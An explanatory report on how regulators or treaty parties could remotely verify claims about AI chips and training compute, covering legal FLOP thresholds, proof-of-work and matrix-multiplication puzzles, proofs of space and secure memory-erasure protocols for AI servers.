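# Verifying claims about AI compute remotely, without physical inspection

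## What does it mean to verify a claim about AI compute from outside?

Remote verification of AI compute means checking a party's claims about its AI chips, or about the computing it did with them, without sending inspectors to the site. "Compute" means computing power, and can refer to either the hardware or the amount of work the hardware does. The prover makes the claim and has to support it, and the verifier checks it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses these terms for states under a treaty, but they also fit a company and its regulator. In both cases, the verifier wants evidence that doesn't depend on the prover's honesty.

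Compute attracts this attention because it is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are files that anyone can copy without leaving a trace. Chips are physical objects that fill large buildings, draw a lot of power and come from very few factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

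Satellite images can reveal a big data centre whether or not its owner agrees, but not what the chips inside are computing. Verifying that requires the prover to take part, which Harack and colleagues call cooperative verification. The term is slightly misleading, because a prover who has agreed to answer questions may still lie.

The question has become practical in the autumn of 2026. In September the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) and agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, though neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military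 AI*). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for the industry to slow down and for third-party evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). None of this limits chips or training runs yet, but if a limit comes, each side will want to see that the other is keeping it. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing with what existed in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would probably change that.

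### Chips, operations and the compute formula

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, which involves multiplying large grids of numbers repeatedly. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. These measures are easy to confuse, and rules exist for both. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, told companies to report any cluster of chips with a combined speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, regardless of how they used it.

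The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion (about 10^15) FLOP per second in the worked examples of the European Commission (2025). The version used there also has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package that holds the model while it runs. A chip whose memory is full of something else has no room for a large model, so some remote tests target memory instead of speed.

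The Commission's guidelines for companies that must estimate their own training compute give this formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP on these chips therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

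A verifier who knows the number of chips and the number of days but can't see the prover's logs has to guess utilisation. Those 100,000 chips could have done at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, at 100% utilisation. The minimum is zero, since they could have sat idle or done other work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, makes the same point about the records of cloud companies that rent out chips. It says that multiplying chips by hours gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

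Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × training tokens (the word fragments it trains on). One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2. The comparison catches careless false reports but does little against someone who invents a consistent set of inputs, and they concede that their method can't detect fraudulent reporting.

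Training compute as the law defines it differs from the total number of operations the chips performed. For the largest models, the European Commission counts the operations spent on generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It lets developers leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research that yields only lessons for the staff, and the training of a parent model from which a smaller one learns. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision, although chips run faster at low precision. So even with a perfect meter on every chip, someone would still have to sort the operations by purpose to get the legal figure. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

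### The legal thresholds

The two numbers that matter most at present are 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in three US states.

The EU's threshold is in Article 51 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and has duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.

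The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023 and looks outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. The Act was amended in July, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

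In the United States, the laws of California, New York and Illinois set the compute threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's law, the RAISE Act, covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Illinois's law covers anyone who trains above the threshold but reserves some provisions for large companies, according to American Legal Blogger. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, and this requirement starts in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audits as the law's new element.

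Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts only a handful of models above the American threshold so far, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The state laws may not last in their present form, since a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override much of them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks the override makes an otherwise good bill harmful as written.

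With 100,000 of the chips in the worked example, a developer could reach the European threshold in less than three days. In both Europe and the American states, whether a law applies initially depends on the developer's own count.

### Four kinds of claim

"We have complied" can hide several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

A prover may claim that certain hardware exists, say 50,000 chips of a given model. It may claim that the hardware is in a particular place, which matters to a government that allowed chip exports to one country and worries that the chips have moved to another. It may claim that a training run used a certain amount of compute. Or it may claim completeness, meaning that it has declared all the work it did.

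*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists locating chips and verifying the work done on them as separate unsolved problems. Erben and colleagues distinguish a developer who under-reports a run from one who never reports it. The second developer is much harder to catch. Even a flawless check of a declared run in one data centre cannot reveal an undeclared run in another. Verifiers need records and recalculation to check a declared run, but to find a hidden one they need to search for large clusters and their owners.

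Claiming completeness means claiming that there were no hidden runs. Finding one would refute the claim, but supporting it requires accounting for every chip that could have done the work.

### Challenge and response

In most remote tests, the verifier sends a challenge, the prover computes an answer on the hardware in question, and the verifier checks the answer and often how long it took to arrive. A few cryptographic tools make this work between parties who distrust each other.

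The basic tool is the hash function, which turns any data, from one word to a whole model, into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody has a feasible way to recover the data from the fingerprint or to find other data that match it.

A fingerprint can serve as a commitment. The prover publishes the fingerprint of its training records today and keeps the records private. A year later it hands them over, the verifier computes the fingerprint again, and a match shows that nobody has altered the records since. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, builds on this for a possible US-China treaty in which each side would commit to its computations as it ran them and later reveal them only to jointly inspected code, so that neither had to show the other its secrets. A commitment doesn't show that the records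 were true in the first place, since a prover can commit to a false log just as easily.

The nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier puts into the challenge. Suppose the verifier has a copy of a file and wants to know whether the prover still has one too. If the verifier asks only for the file's fingerprint, the prover could have recorded it years ago and deleted the file. The verifier can prevent this by asking for the fingerprint of the file joined to a nonce it has just chosen, which the prover can't work out from the old record.

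There are three general ways to fool a remote test:

- Outsourcing: the prover answers with hardware other than the hardware under test, such as rented chips in another country.
- Preparing answers in advance: the prover works out or stores the answers before the challenge comes, and does little or no work when it does.
- False identity: one device poses as another, or as several.

Nonces work fairly well against stored answers. They help less when the prover knows what kind of test to expect, and Harack warns that a prover who knows the tests in detail could pass them while defeating their purpose. Outsourcing and false identity are harder to rule out, because a correct number is the same whichever machine computed it.

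### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose the verifier sends a puzzle that would keep 10,000 chips of a known type busy for an hour. If the right answer comes back within the hour, the prover had access to at least about that much computing power.

If the answer takes ten hours, the prover may have 1,000 chips, or it may have 10,000 and have left 9,000 out of the test. The verifier receives the same messages either way. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because the prover can still hold back chips. Any test that the prover can fail on purpose has this limit, so a pass is evidence of capacity, but the verifier can learn little from a fail.

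Unfortunately, most rules require proof of an upper bound on compute rather than a lower one. A developer who wants to avoid the EU's extra duties has to show that training its model took no more than 10^25 FLOP. A treaty that capped chips or training runs would require each party to show that it had stayed under the cap. A prover with something to hide therefore benefits from understating its compute.

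Lower bounds still have uses. An exporter may want to know that the chips it sold are still where the buyer said they would be, in which case the buyer has to produce evidence of possession. A lower bound can also help establish an upper bound if the verifier knows the total number of chips from another source. If sales records show that a prover bought 100,000 chips, and a test shows all 100,000 busy with declared work, none of those chips is free for anything else during the test. But the upper bound holds only if the sales records include every chip the prover has.

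### How remote is remote?

Remote verification covers a range of arrangements. At one end, someone visits once to install instruments that the verifier then reads from a distance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors, fitted to existing hardware, that would detect tampering and send signed readings. They would report how much energy each chip used and how the chips communicated, but not the content of the computation.

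Other arrangements rely on existing records or hardware. A cloud company can share its billing and usage records, but the verifier then has to trust that company, and Erben and colleagues point out that the company and the developer are sometimes the same. The chip can also sign a statement about what it is and what software it runs. In that case, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and rely on a key inside the hardware staying secret.

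In the most minimal setup, the verifier and the prover share only a network connection. The verifier sends numbers and the prover sends numbers back. Nobody installs anything or relies on a third company, and the verifier's only evidence is the answers and their timing.

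## Can a puzzle show how much computing power someone has?

With only a network connection, a verifier can estimate how fast the prover computes. It sends puzzles that take a known amount of computation on average to solve, and times the answers. An answer that takes a lot of work to find but very little to check is called a proof of work.

The idea began as a remedy for spam. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that mail programs reject any message whose sender hadn't done a small computation on it. At ten seconds a message, someone writing to a friend would hardly notice, but mailing a million strangers would take one computer about four months. The function needed to be moderately hard to compute, easy to check, and require no less work per message in bulk. The bulk condition also matters to a verifier of compute, because without it 10,000 correct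 answers may have taken far less than 10,000 times the work of one.

One of their candidates was finding a square root modulo a large prime, which means using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. With a 1,024-bit prime, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications by any method they knew of, and checking it takes one.

### Timing a search

Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, described a simpler puzzle, which he had first proposed in 1997 without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work. In the version for live connections, the verifier sends a nonce and the prover looks for a number x such that

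H(nonce, x) < target

where H is a hash function and the fingerprint counts as a large number. The fingerprints of a good hash function are as unpredictable as dice rolls, so the prover can do no better than try one x after another. The verifier checks the winning x with a single hash.

If each try succeeds with probability p, the prover needs 1/p tries on average. Suppose the target is low enough that a winning fingerprint must begin with 32 zero bits. Then p is 1 in 2^32, and the search takes about 4.3 billion tries, or 4.3 seconds on a machine that does a billion hashes per second.

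One solving time is very weak evidence of a machine's speed, because luck plays such a large part. Solving times follow an exponential distribution. If a machine does R hashes per second and each hash has probability p of solving the puzzle, the chance that it is still searching after t seconds is e^(−Rpt). With an average of 4.3 seconds, about one search in twenty takes more than 13 seconds and about one in ten takes less than half a second. Failed attempts don't shorten the remaining wait, so after ten unlucky seconds the expected wait is still another 4.3 seconds. If several machines search at once, R is their combined speed.

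To get a useful estimate, the verifier needs many solutions. If n solutions take S seconds in total, the estimated speed is

R ≈ n / (p × S)

The total time S has a mean of n/(Rp) and a standard deviation of √n/(Rp), so the relative error is about 1/√n. Measuring 100 solutions gives the speed to within about 10%, and measuring 10,000 gives it to within about 1%.

Collecting 10,000 solutions at 4.3 seconds each would take 12 hours. But the error depends on the number of solutions, not their difficulty, so the verifier can make the puzzles 100 times easier and collect 10,000 solutions in seven minutes. Back credits this use of many small puzzles to Juels and Brainard. The method stops working when the puzzles become so short that network delay makes up much of the measured time.

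Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) turn these statistics into a pass mark in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. The verifier counts solutions in a fixed period and sets the pass mark by deciding how often it is willing to fail an honest prover. If the claimed speed should produce 100 solutions and the verifier accepts a 5% risk of this, the pass mark is 84, but a prover with only 80% of the claimed speed still passes about a third of the time. If the test is long enough that the claimed speed should produce 10,000 solutions, the pass mark rises to roughly 9,840, and even a prover with 95% of the claimed speed will almost never reach it.

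So the statistics are in good shape. The trouble is what they measure.

### Hashing speed and AI speed

Data-centre GPUs get most of their AI performance from special matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. According to Monfared and colleagues, matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. A hash puzzle runs on the GPU's ordinary cores, not its matrix units, so two chips can hash at the same speed and differ enormously in how fast they train a model.

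Some hardware is also built only to hash. Bitcoin uses a Hashcash-style puzzle to decide who adds the next block of transactions and collects the reward. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) points out that miners have to keep buying specialised chips (ASICs) to stay competitive. These chips are far faster at the puzzle than any GPU but can't train anything, so a prover with a room full of them could pass a hash test meant for a large GPU cluster.

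Memory-hard puzzles were the first answer to this problem. Processors differ widely in speed but much less in how long they take to fetch data from memory, so a puzzle that consists mostly of fetching narrows the gap between machines. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* describes an early example that ran only about four times slower on a 233 MHz set-top box than on a 3.06 GHz workstation, whose clock was 13 times faster.

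Argon2, a newer function of this kind, fills a block of memory with scrambled data and then reads from it in an order that depends on the data it has just read. A specialised chip would need plenty of fast memory to keep up, which removes much of its advantage. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2 with a megabyte of memory for each of the many searches a GPU runs in parallel, so that the puzzle keeps the GPU's high-bandwidth memory busy.

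That makes the puzzle harder to pass with mining hardware. But Argon2's arithmetic still runs on the ordinary cores, so the verifier learns about memory and general-purpose computing and has to guess the speed of the matrix units.

### Matrix puzzles

The obvious remedy is to make each try a matrix multiplication. In Monfared and colleagues' version, the prover takes a random seed from the verifier and hashes it to generate two large, random-looking matrices, A and B. It multiplies them to get C, then hashes C together with the seed. If the resulting hash is below the target, the prover has solved the puzzle. Otherwise, it generates the next pair of matrices by hashing and tries again. The number of tries is random in the same way as in Hashcash, so the same statistics apply.

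They ran it on an H100 with matrices of 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of these takes about 2 × 32,768^3, or 7 × 10^13, operations, which the chip would finish in about 0.07 seconds at its peak speed.

The verifier now has to check that C really is the product of A and B, since otherwise the prover could skip the multiplication and hash made-up matrices. Doing the multiplication again would settle it, but the verifier may not own an AI chip. Rusins Freivalds published a much cheaper check in 1977:

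1. The verifier picks a random vector r, a column of zeros and ones as long as the matrices are wide.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r, which gives Cr.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong. If they agree, the verifier repeats the check with a new r until it is satisfied.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. To see how a wrong C gets caught, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the prover returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the verifier computes A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so it rejects C. It also rejects C with r = (1, 1). The wrong product passes with the other two of the four possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 0), because they multiply the bad entry by zero.

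However large the matrices are, a false product C passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and passes five rounds with probability at most 1/32. This is because calculating Cr multiplies any wrong entry of C by a single entry of r, which is either 0 or 1. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of those two values can make the errors in that row cancel out. The prover must not know r before it hands over C, or it could choose errors that cancel.

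Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, at about 2n^2 operations each, while multiplying the matrices themselves takes about 2n^3. Five rounds therefore take about 30n^2 operations, which is fewer by a factor of n/15, or roughly 2,000 for n = 32,768. If a 1 in 32 chance of being fooled is too high, 20 rounds bring it below one in a million and still take over 500 times fewer operations than multiplying the matrices.

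The verifier needs all of C to run the check, and C contains over a billion numbers, which take up more than two gigabytes even at two bytes each. The prover only has to send C for a winning try, so the verifier can limit traffic by making wins rare.

Rounding is a more awkward problem, because Freivalds' argument assumes exact arithmetic, while AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which they round after each step. A(Br) and Cr involve the same numbers in a different order, so they can differ slightly even when the prover has done everything right. Monfared and colleagues suggest either using exact arithmetic with remainders, as in the square-root puzzle, or allowing a small tolerance. However, exact arithmetic differs somewhat from what the chip does in training, and a tolerance lets through any error within it.

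### Can the work be useful?

All these puzzles take chips away from useful work. Dwork and Naor ended their paper by hoping for a puzzle whose solution "serves some additional purpose", but for a long time nobody had one. Komargodski and Weinstein recount that the first formal attempt, by Ball and colleagues in 2017, required so much extra work that its creators withdrew every claim of usefulness. In 2019, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, judged the goal "probably not feasible".

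The first version of *Proofs of Useful Work* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposed a method for matrix multiplication. The prover chooses the matrices, so it can use ones it needs to multiply anyway, for example to run a language model. This is attractive to a verifier because chips could prove their speed all day while doing their normal work.

The prover must first add noise, which stops it from choosing easy matrices, such as ones full of zeros. It hashes the verifier's seed together with A and B, and the hash determines two noise matrices, E and F, which the prover can't predict. It then computes (A + E)(B + F).

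If E and F were completely random, this would take a full multiplication no matter what A and B were. But an honest prover wants AB, and to recover it would have to subtract the effect of the noise, which takes two more full multiplications. A cheating prover who only wanted the proof would do a third of the honest prover's work.

Komargodski and colleagues therefore build E and F by multiplying two much smaller matrices for each, one tall and thin and the other short and wide. Noise with this structure, called low-rank noise, takes little computation to remove. But it also takes little computation to multiply, so a prover who sets A and B to zero can again avoid most of the work.

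The solution is to hash the steps of the calculation instead of its final result. Computers multiply large matrices block by block, adding to a running total for each block of the answer. Each addition involves two small blocks of noise, which look completely random even though the whole matrix doesn't. Multiplying matrices of size 32,768 in blocks of size 64 produces about 134 million of these running totals, and a prover who used zeros for A and B would still have to compute them.

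Komargodski and Weinstein prove that the prover gets the right AB back, that the blocks of noise are very close to random, and that the extra work's share of the total shrinks toward zero as the matrices grow. The difficulty of cheating rests on an unproven conjecture that nobody can compute all the running totals for two random low-rank matrices substantially faster than by the best known general methods. They show that one natural shortcut saves nothing, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but the assumption is new, and they list finding a scheme based on better-studied assumptions as an open problem.

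Komargodski and Weinstein measured the extra work by timing their program on five matrix shapes taken from the language models Llama 70B and DeepSeek-V3. It was between 8% and 34% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. The program multiplies 8-bit integers, which some trained models run on. The scheme doesn't yet cover ordinary training, which uses floating-point arithmetic, and they leave that as an open problem.

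### Pearl

The method is already used on a large scale. Pearl, a cryptocurrency, pays miners for these proofs, and Hashrate Index describes its design as a copy of Bitcoin's with a different puzzle. Blockworks' *Make Mining Useful Again* reports that another blockchain, Nockchain, also planned to adopt matrix multiplication. In May 2026 the cloud company Together AI announced a partnership with Pearl. It said GPUs could earn Pearl's tokens while training or running AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*.

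Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, estimated that the network had the power of about 320,000 RTX 3090 consumer GPUs and produced no useful AI computation. He wrote a miner that multiplied random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its proofs. The pool was following the protocol, which checks that the multiplication is right but not where the matrices came from. Basu considered adding a statistical test to tell random matrices from real model weights, but found that a miner could imitate the statistics with almost no extra work.

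"No useful computation at all" goes further than his evidence. He found no trace of AI software in the most popular mining program, but he only searched it for telltale text, which he admits isn't conclusive. His sample of 8,012 machines came from one pool with about a fifth of the network's power. Still, miners have little incentive to do useful computation. He estimates that running a real model alongside the mining would reduce a miner's mining speed by 10–30% and earn nothing extra from the protocol. Basu notes that Dikshit, Emami and colleagues (2025) were similarly sceptical in *SoK*, after surveying more than 50 proposals for useful mining.

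Random matrices are less of a problem for a regulator than for an investor in Pearl, because multiplying them still occupies real chips and so can show how much hardware someone has. But the regulator can't tell from a stream of valid proofs whether those chips were training a model, serving customers or just multiplying random matrices.

### What a pass is worth

A matrix puzzle rules out some substitutes for GPUs. In Basu's tests, a single AMD data-centre GPU, the MI300X, ran Pearl's puzzle more than 8,000 times faster than an eight-core server processor, so faking a large GPU cluster with ordinary servers would be impractical.

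A puzzle is much worse at telling one kind of GPU from another. The MI300X was nearly four times as fast as an RTX 3090, so four 3090s would have looked much like one MI300X. Basu tried to identify miners' GPUs from their speeds, but could not tell a fast model running below its normal clock speed from the next model down. The verifier measures only the combined speed of the chips that took part, which is a lower bound on what the prover has.

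A solved puzzle also doesn't show whose chips solved it. When others suggested puzzles that a solver couldn't split among several machines, Back replied in 2002 that an attacker could give each machine a whole puzzle, and that one client could easily pose as many clients. Two companies could pass on different days with the same borrowed chips. Monfared and colleagues try to make outsourcing slow enough to notice, but their method allows outsourcing to another GPU of the same model, and they present their measurements as indicators rather than proof.

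Basu rented all his hardware, for about $50 in total, and the pool paid him like any other miner. On the rental market he used, the median price of an H100 one day in late May was $4.18 an hour. At that price, renting 10,000 for an hour-long test would cost about $42,000, far less than owning them. But the market listed only ten offers of H100s that day. A prover could easily rent enough chips to fake a claim to a few dozen, but to fake 10,000 they would have to find someone with a very large data centre to spare.

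## Can a remote test show how much memory a machine has, or that it has been wiped?

A verifier can test a prover's memory instead of its speed. A proof of space is evidence that the prover has set aside a given amount of memory or storage. A proof of secure erasure is evidence that the prover has overwritten a device's memory with data the verifier chose, which leaves no room for what was there before. In both cases, the prover fills the memory and the verifier then asks for random pieces of the contents.

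### Labels on a graph

*Proofs of Space*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, describes a hypothetical free email service that wants to stop spammers from opening thousands of accounts by making each new account tie up 100 GB of the user's disk. The service could send every user a random file of that size and occasionally ask for a few bits from random positions. Nobody can compress random data, so the user would have to keep the file. But the service would have to send 100 GB to everyone who signs up.

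To avoid this, the user's computer has to generate the file itself from a short message. But it could then delete the file and regenerate it when the next question comes, so regenerating even a small piece has to be slow. Some obvious choices of file don't meet this requirement. For example, the user could store a table for undoing a scrambling function, but a known shortcut would let a cheat answer questions about a trillion-entry table using about a million units of storage and a million steps of work.

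Dziembowski and colleagues instead use a graph, which here means a set of numbered points, each linked to some earlier points called its parents.

1. The verifier sends a short message that determines a hash function H.
2. The prover works through the points in order and gives each one a label. If point n has parents p1 to pk, its label is L(n) = H(n, L(p1), …, L(pk)).
3. The prover stores the labels and sends the verifier one fingerprint that commits it to all of them.
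4. Whenever the verifier wants to check, it picks a few points at random and the prover returns their labels.

The fingerprint in step 3 is the top of a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the labels in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To show that a label belongs to a committed set of a billion, the prover sends only about 30 of these hashes, so the verifier needs almost no storage. The verifier can also ask for a label together with its parents' labels and redo the hash, which catches a prover who filled the memory with made-up values.

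### Trading computation for memory

Suppose each point had a single parent, the point just before it, and the prover had to store a million labels. The prover could pass the test with a thousandth of the memory it claimed by keeping every thousandth label and deleting the rest. If asked about a missing label, it would recompute that label from the nearest earlier one it had stored. This would take at most 999 hashes, which a server processor can do in well under a millisecond.

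A good graph has enough links to prevent this. Whichever labels the prover deletes, many of them lie at the end of a long path of other deleted labels, which the prover has to recompute first. For one of their graphs, Dziembowski and colleagues prove that a cheating prover must either keep storage proportional to the full amount or do work proportional to that amount at every check.

The prover can still recompute data instead of storing it, and a data centre full of GPUs can do a lot of hashing. The prover could therefore use its memory for something else between checks and refill it before the next one. Unless the checks are unannounced and the verifier times the answers, a pass only shows that the memory was available around the time of the check.

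A user can also still outsource the storage to a cheap disk or a rented machine instead of using high-bandwidth memory. Dziembowski and colleagues do block one kind of false identity. A user can't back two accounts with the same stored data, because each set of labels depends on an identifier, such as an email address.

### Compression in the Chia network

Chia is a cryptocurrency that rewards users for setting aside disk space. They fill the space with files called plots, and the network repeatedly challenges them to find entries in those files.

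Developers found that, with the original plot format, they could store a smaller version of a plot and recompute the missing parts at each challenge. Chia Network's *Community Call* (2026) puts the space saved by the best-known tools at about 50%, so their users could get credit for twice the disk space they had. Chia's own software later added support for compressed plots and displayed "raw" and "effective" space separately.

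Chia's answer is a new format that makes the user build a chain of 16 links from stored data at each challenge. According to Chia Network, this takes an honest user about 60,000 hashes. Leaving out one bit of each stored value creates false matches at every link, which raises the work to about 536 million hashes. Leaving out two bits raises it to 23 trillion. The company estimates that the best attack with a top consumer GPU would save 2.5% of the space, or less than 1% after accounting for the cost of the hardware. It scheduled the new format to become valid at block 9,562,000, which it expected the blockchain to reach in November 2026. Under the plan, users then have about 256 days to replace their old plots.

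A user could also store nothing and quickly create plots whenever a challenge arrives. Chia Network says it can't completely prevent this but can make it too expensive to be worthwhile. One defence is to challenge each plot more often. In an example schedule from Chia Network (2026), the frequency doubles in 2032 and again in 2035, though the company may change the dates if hardware improves faster or slower than expected.

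Chia only has to make cheating unprofitable. A government hiding a training run might pay a hundred times what the saved memory is worth, so a verifier needs a larger margin than Chia does. Compression would also harm the verifier because a prover that can fit the required labels into half its memory can use the other half for undeclared work.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of space has to show that the prover keeps the memory set aside, while a proof of secure erasure only has to show that the labels filled the memory at some moment, because that destroys whatever was there. The names can be confusing because *Proofs of Space* by Ateniese, Bonacina and colleagues (2013) describes what Dziembowski and colleagues class as proofs of secure erasure.

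Perito and Tsudik proposed the first erasure protocol of this kind in 2010, to clear malware from cheap networked devices such as sensors. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes how it works. The verifier sends as much random data as the device has memory, and the device replies with a hash of all of it. The key for the hash is the last bits to arrive, so the device has to store the data until it has received everything and can start on the hash.

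Later protocols replaced the long message with a short seed and a graph. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published one in 2011, but its running time grew with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias published a faster one in 2014, but it could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

These protocols all assumed that the device was isolated. An infected device with a working radio could pass the data to an accomplice, which would compute the answer while the malware stayed in place. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming other devices nearby. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some frequencies. The paper proves that no protocol can work if the accomplice can be right next to the verifier, but that one can work if the accomplice must stay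 at least some distance away, however small.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into protocols with a provable limit on the chance of cheating. The device fills its memory with labels. The verifier then asks for random labels one at a time, with a very short time limit for each reply. The device may talk to an accomplice before and after each question, but the accomplice is too far away to help within the time limit.

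The device could still try to recompute a missing label on its own. To rule this out, the protocol needs

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes the device can do within the time limit, and γ is the smallest number needed to recompute a missing label.

If this holds, a device that keeps a share f of its memory for something else fails each question with probability about f, and passes r questions in a row with probability about (1 − f)^r. In one of the examples by Bursuc and colleagues, 6 KB of malware hides in a device with 100 KB of memory. The device passes each question with probability 0.94, and 112 in a row with probability about one in a thousand. Getting the same odds against a device that keeps back only 1% would take about 690 questions. These figures assume an attacker who never guesses, and the guarantee for other attackers is weaker.

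Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven erasure protocols on three small microcontrollers, each about a metre from the laptop that acted as verifier. The three protocols from Bursuc and colleagues took between 7 and 31 seconds to erase and check 2 to 8 KB. An H100's high-bandwidth memory is ten million times the size of the largest of these test areas.

### Wiping an AI server

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes 2026 experiments that tried Bursuc and colleagues' graph method on AI hardware. The company wanted a wipe that takes minutes and doesn't require the verifier to trust the prover's machines. It had the server generate the labels itself because sending enough of them to fill a rack of AI servers, which has about 500 TB of memory and storage, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link.

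The first trial used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, with 2 GB of memory. An operating system normally divides memory among programs and doesn't let any of them overwrite all of it, so the engineers built the eraser into a stripped-down version of Linux. Whenever they misjudged which memory Linux needed, Linux stopped the eraser or crashed. They eventually wiped more than 1,900 MB of the memory and all of the attached solid-state disk.

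They then measured a server with H200 GPUs, a later Nvidia data-centre model than the H100. Filling 130 GiB with 32-byte labels takes about 4.4 billion labels. But some labels in a graph are easy to recompute, so the server can keep only the hard ones, which the company calls robust labels. It computes the others along the way and then overwrites them. In total, it has to compute 9.1 trillion labels, more than 2,000 for each one it keeps. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, that would take 61 hours.

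The solution was to divide the memory into small chunks and give each its own graph. Smaller graphs need less scaffolding, and the server can work on many of them at once. The requirement q < γ limits how small they can be. With a round trip of 1 millisecond, a cheating server has time for q = 40,900 hashes. γ has to be a power of two in this design, so its smallest safe value is 65,536. Each graph keeps γ labels, which makes a chunk 2 MiB.

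The engineers used one hash function for the GPU's memory and another for ordinary memory. Each function suits its own processor, which stops anyone from using the GPU to cheat on the main processor's test, or the reverse. By scaling up their measurements, they estimated that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the units that make up Nvidia's rack-sized AI systems, would take 2,565 seconds (about 43 minutes) without disks.

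These are corrected figures. Amodo Design's first version left out part of the requirement to keep only robust labels, and the company published a correction explaining the mistake. The 43 minutes is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments wiped a GB200. It also excludes the challenge phase, for which Amodo Design had not yet published timings. The slow part of that phase is computing the labels the verifier will ask for, which the verifier can do beforehand.

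Disks are much slower. The company filled a 1 TB solid-state disk advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, because such disks use a small part of their capacity as a fast buffer. The average was 160 MiB per second, and filling the disk took about an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 TB of disks could therefore need about 24 hours, or less if it can write to several disks in parallel.

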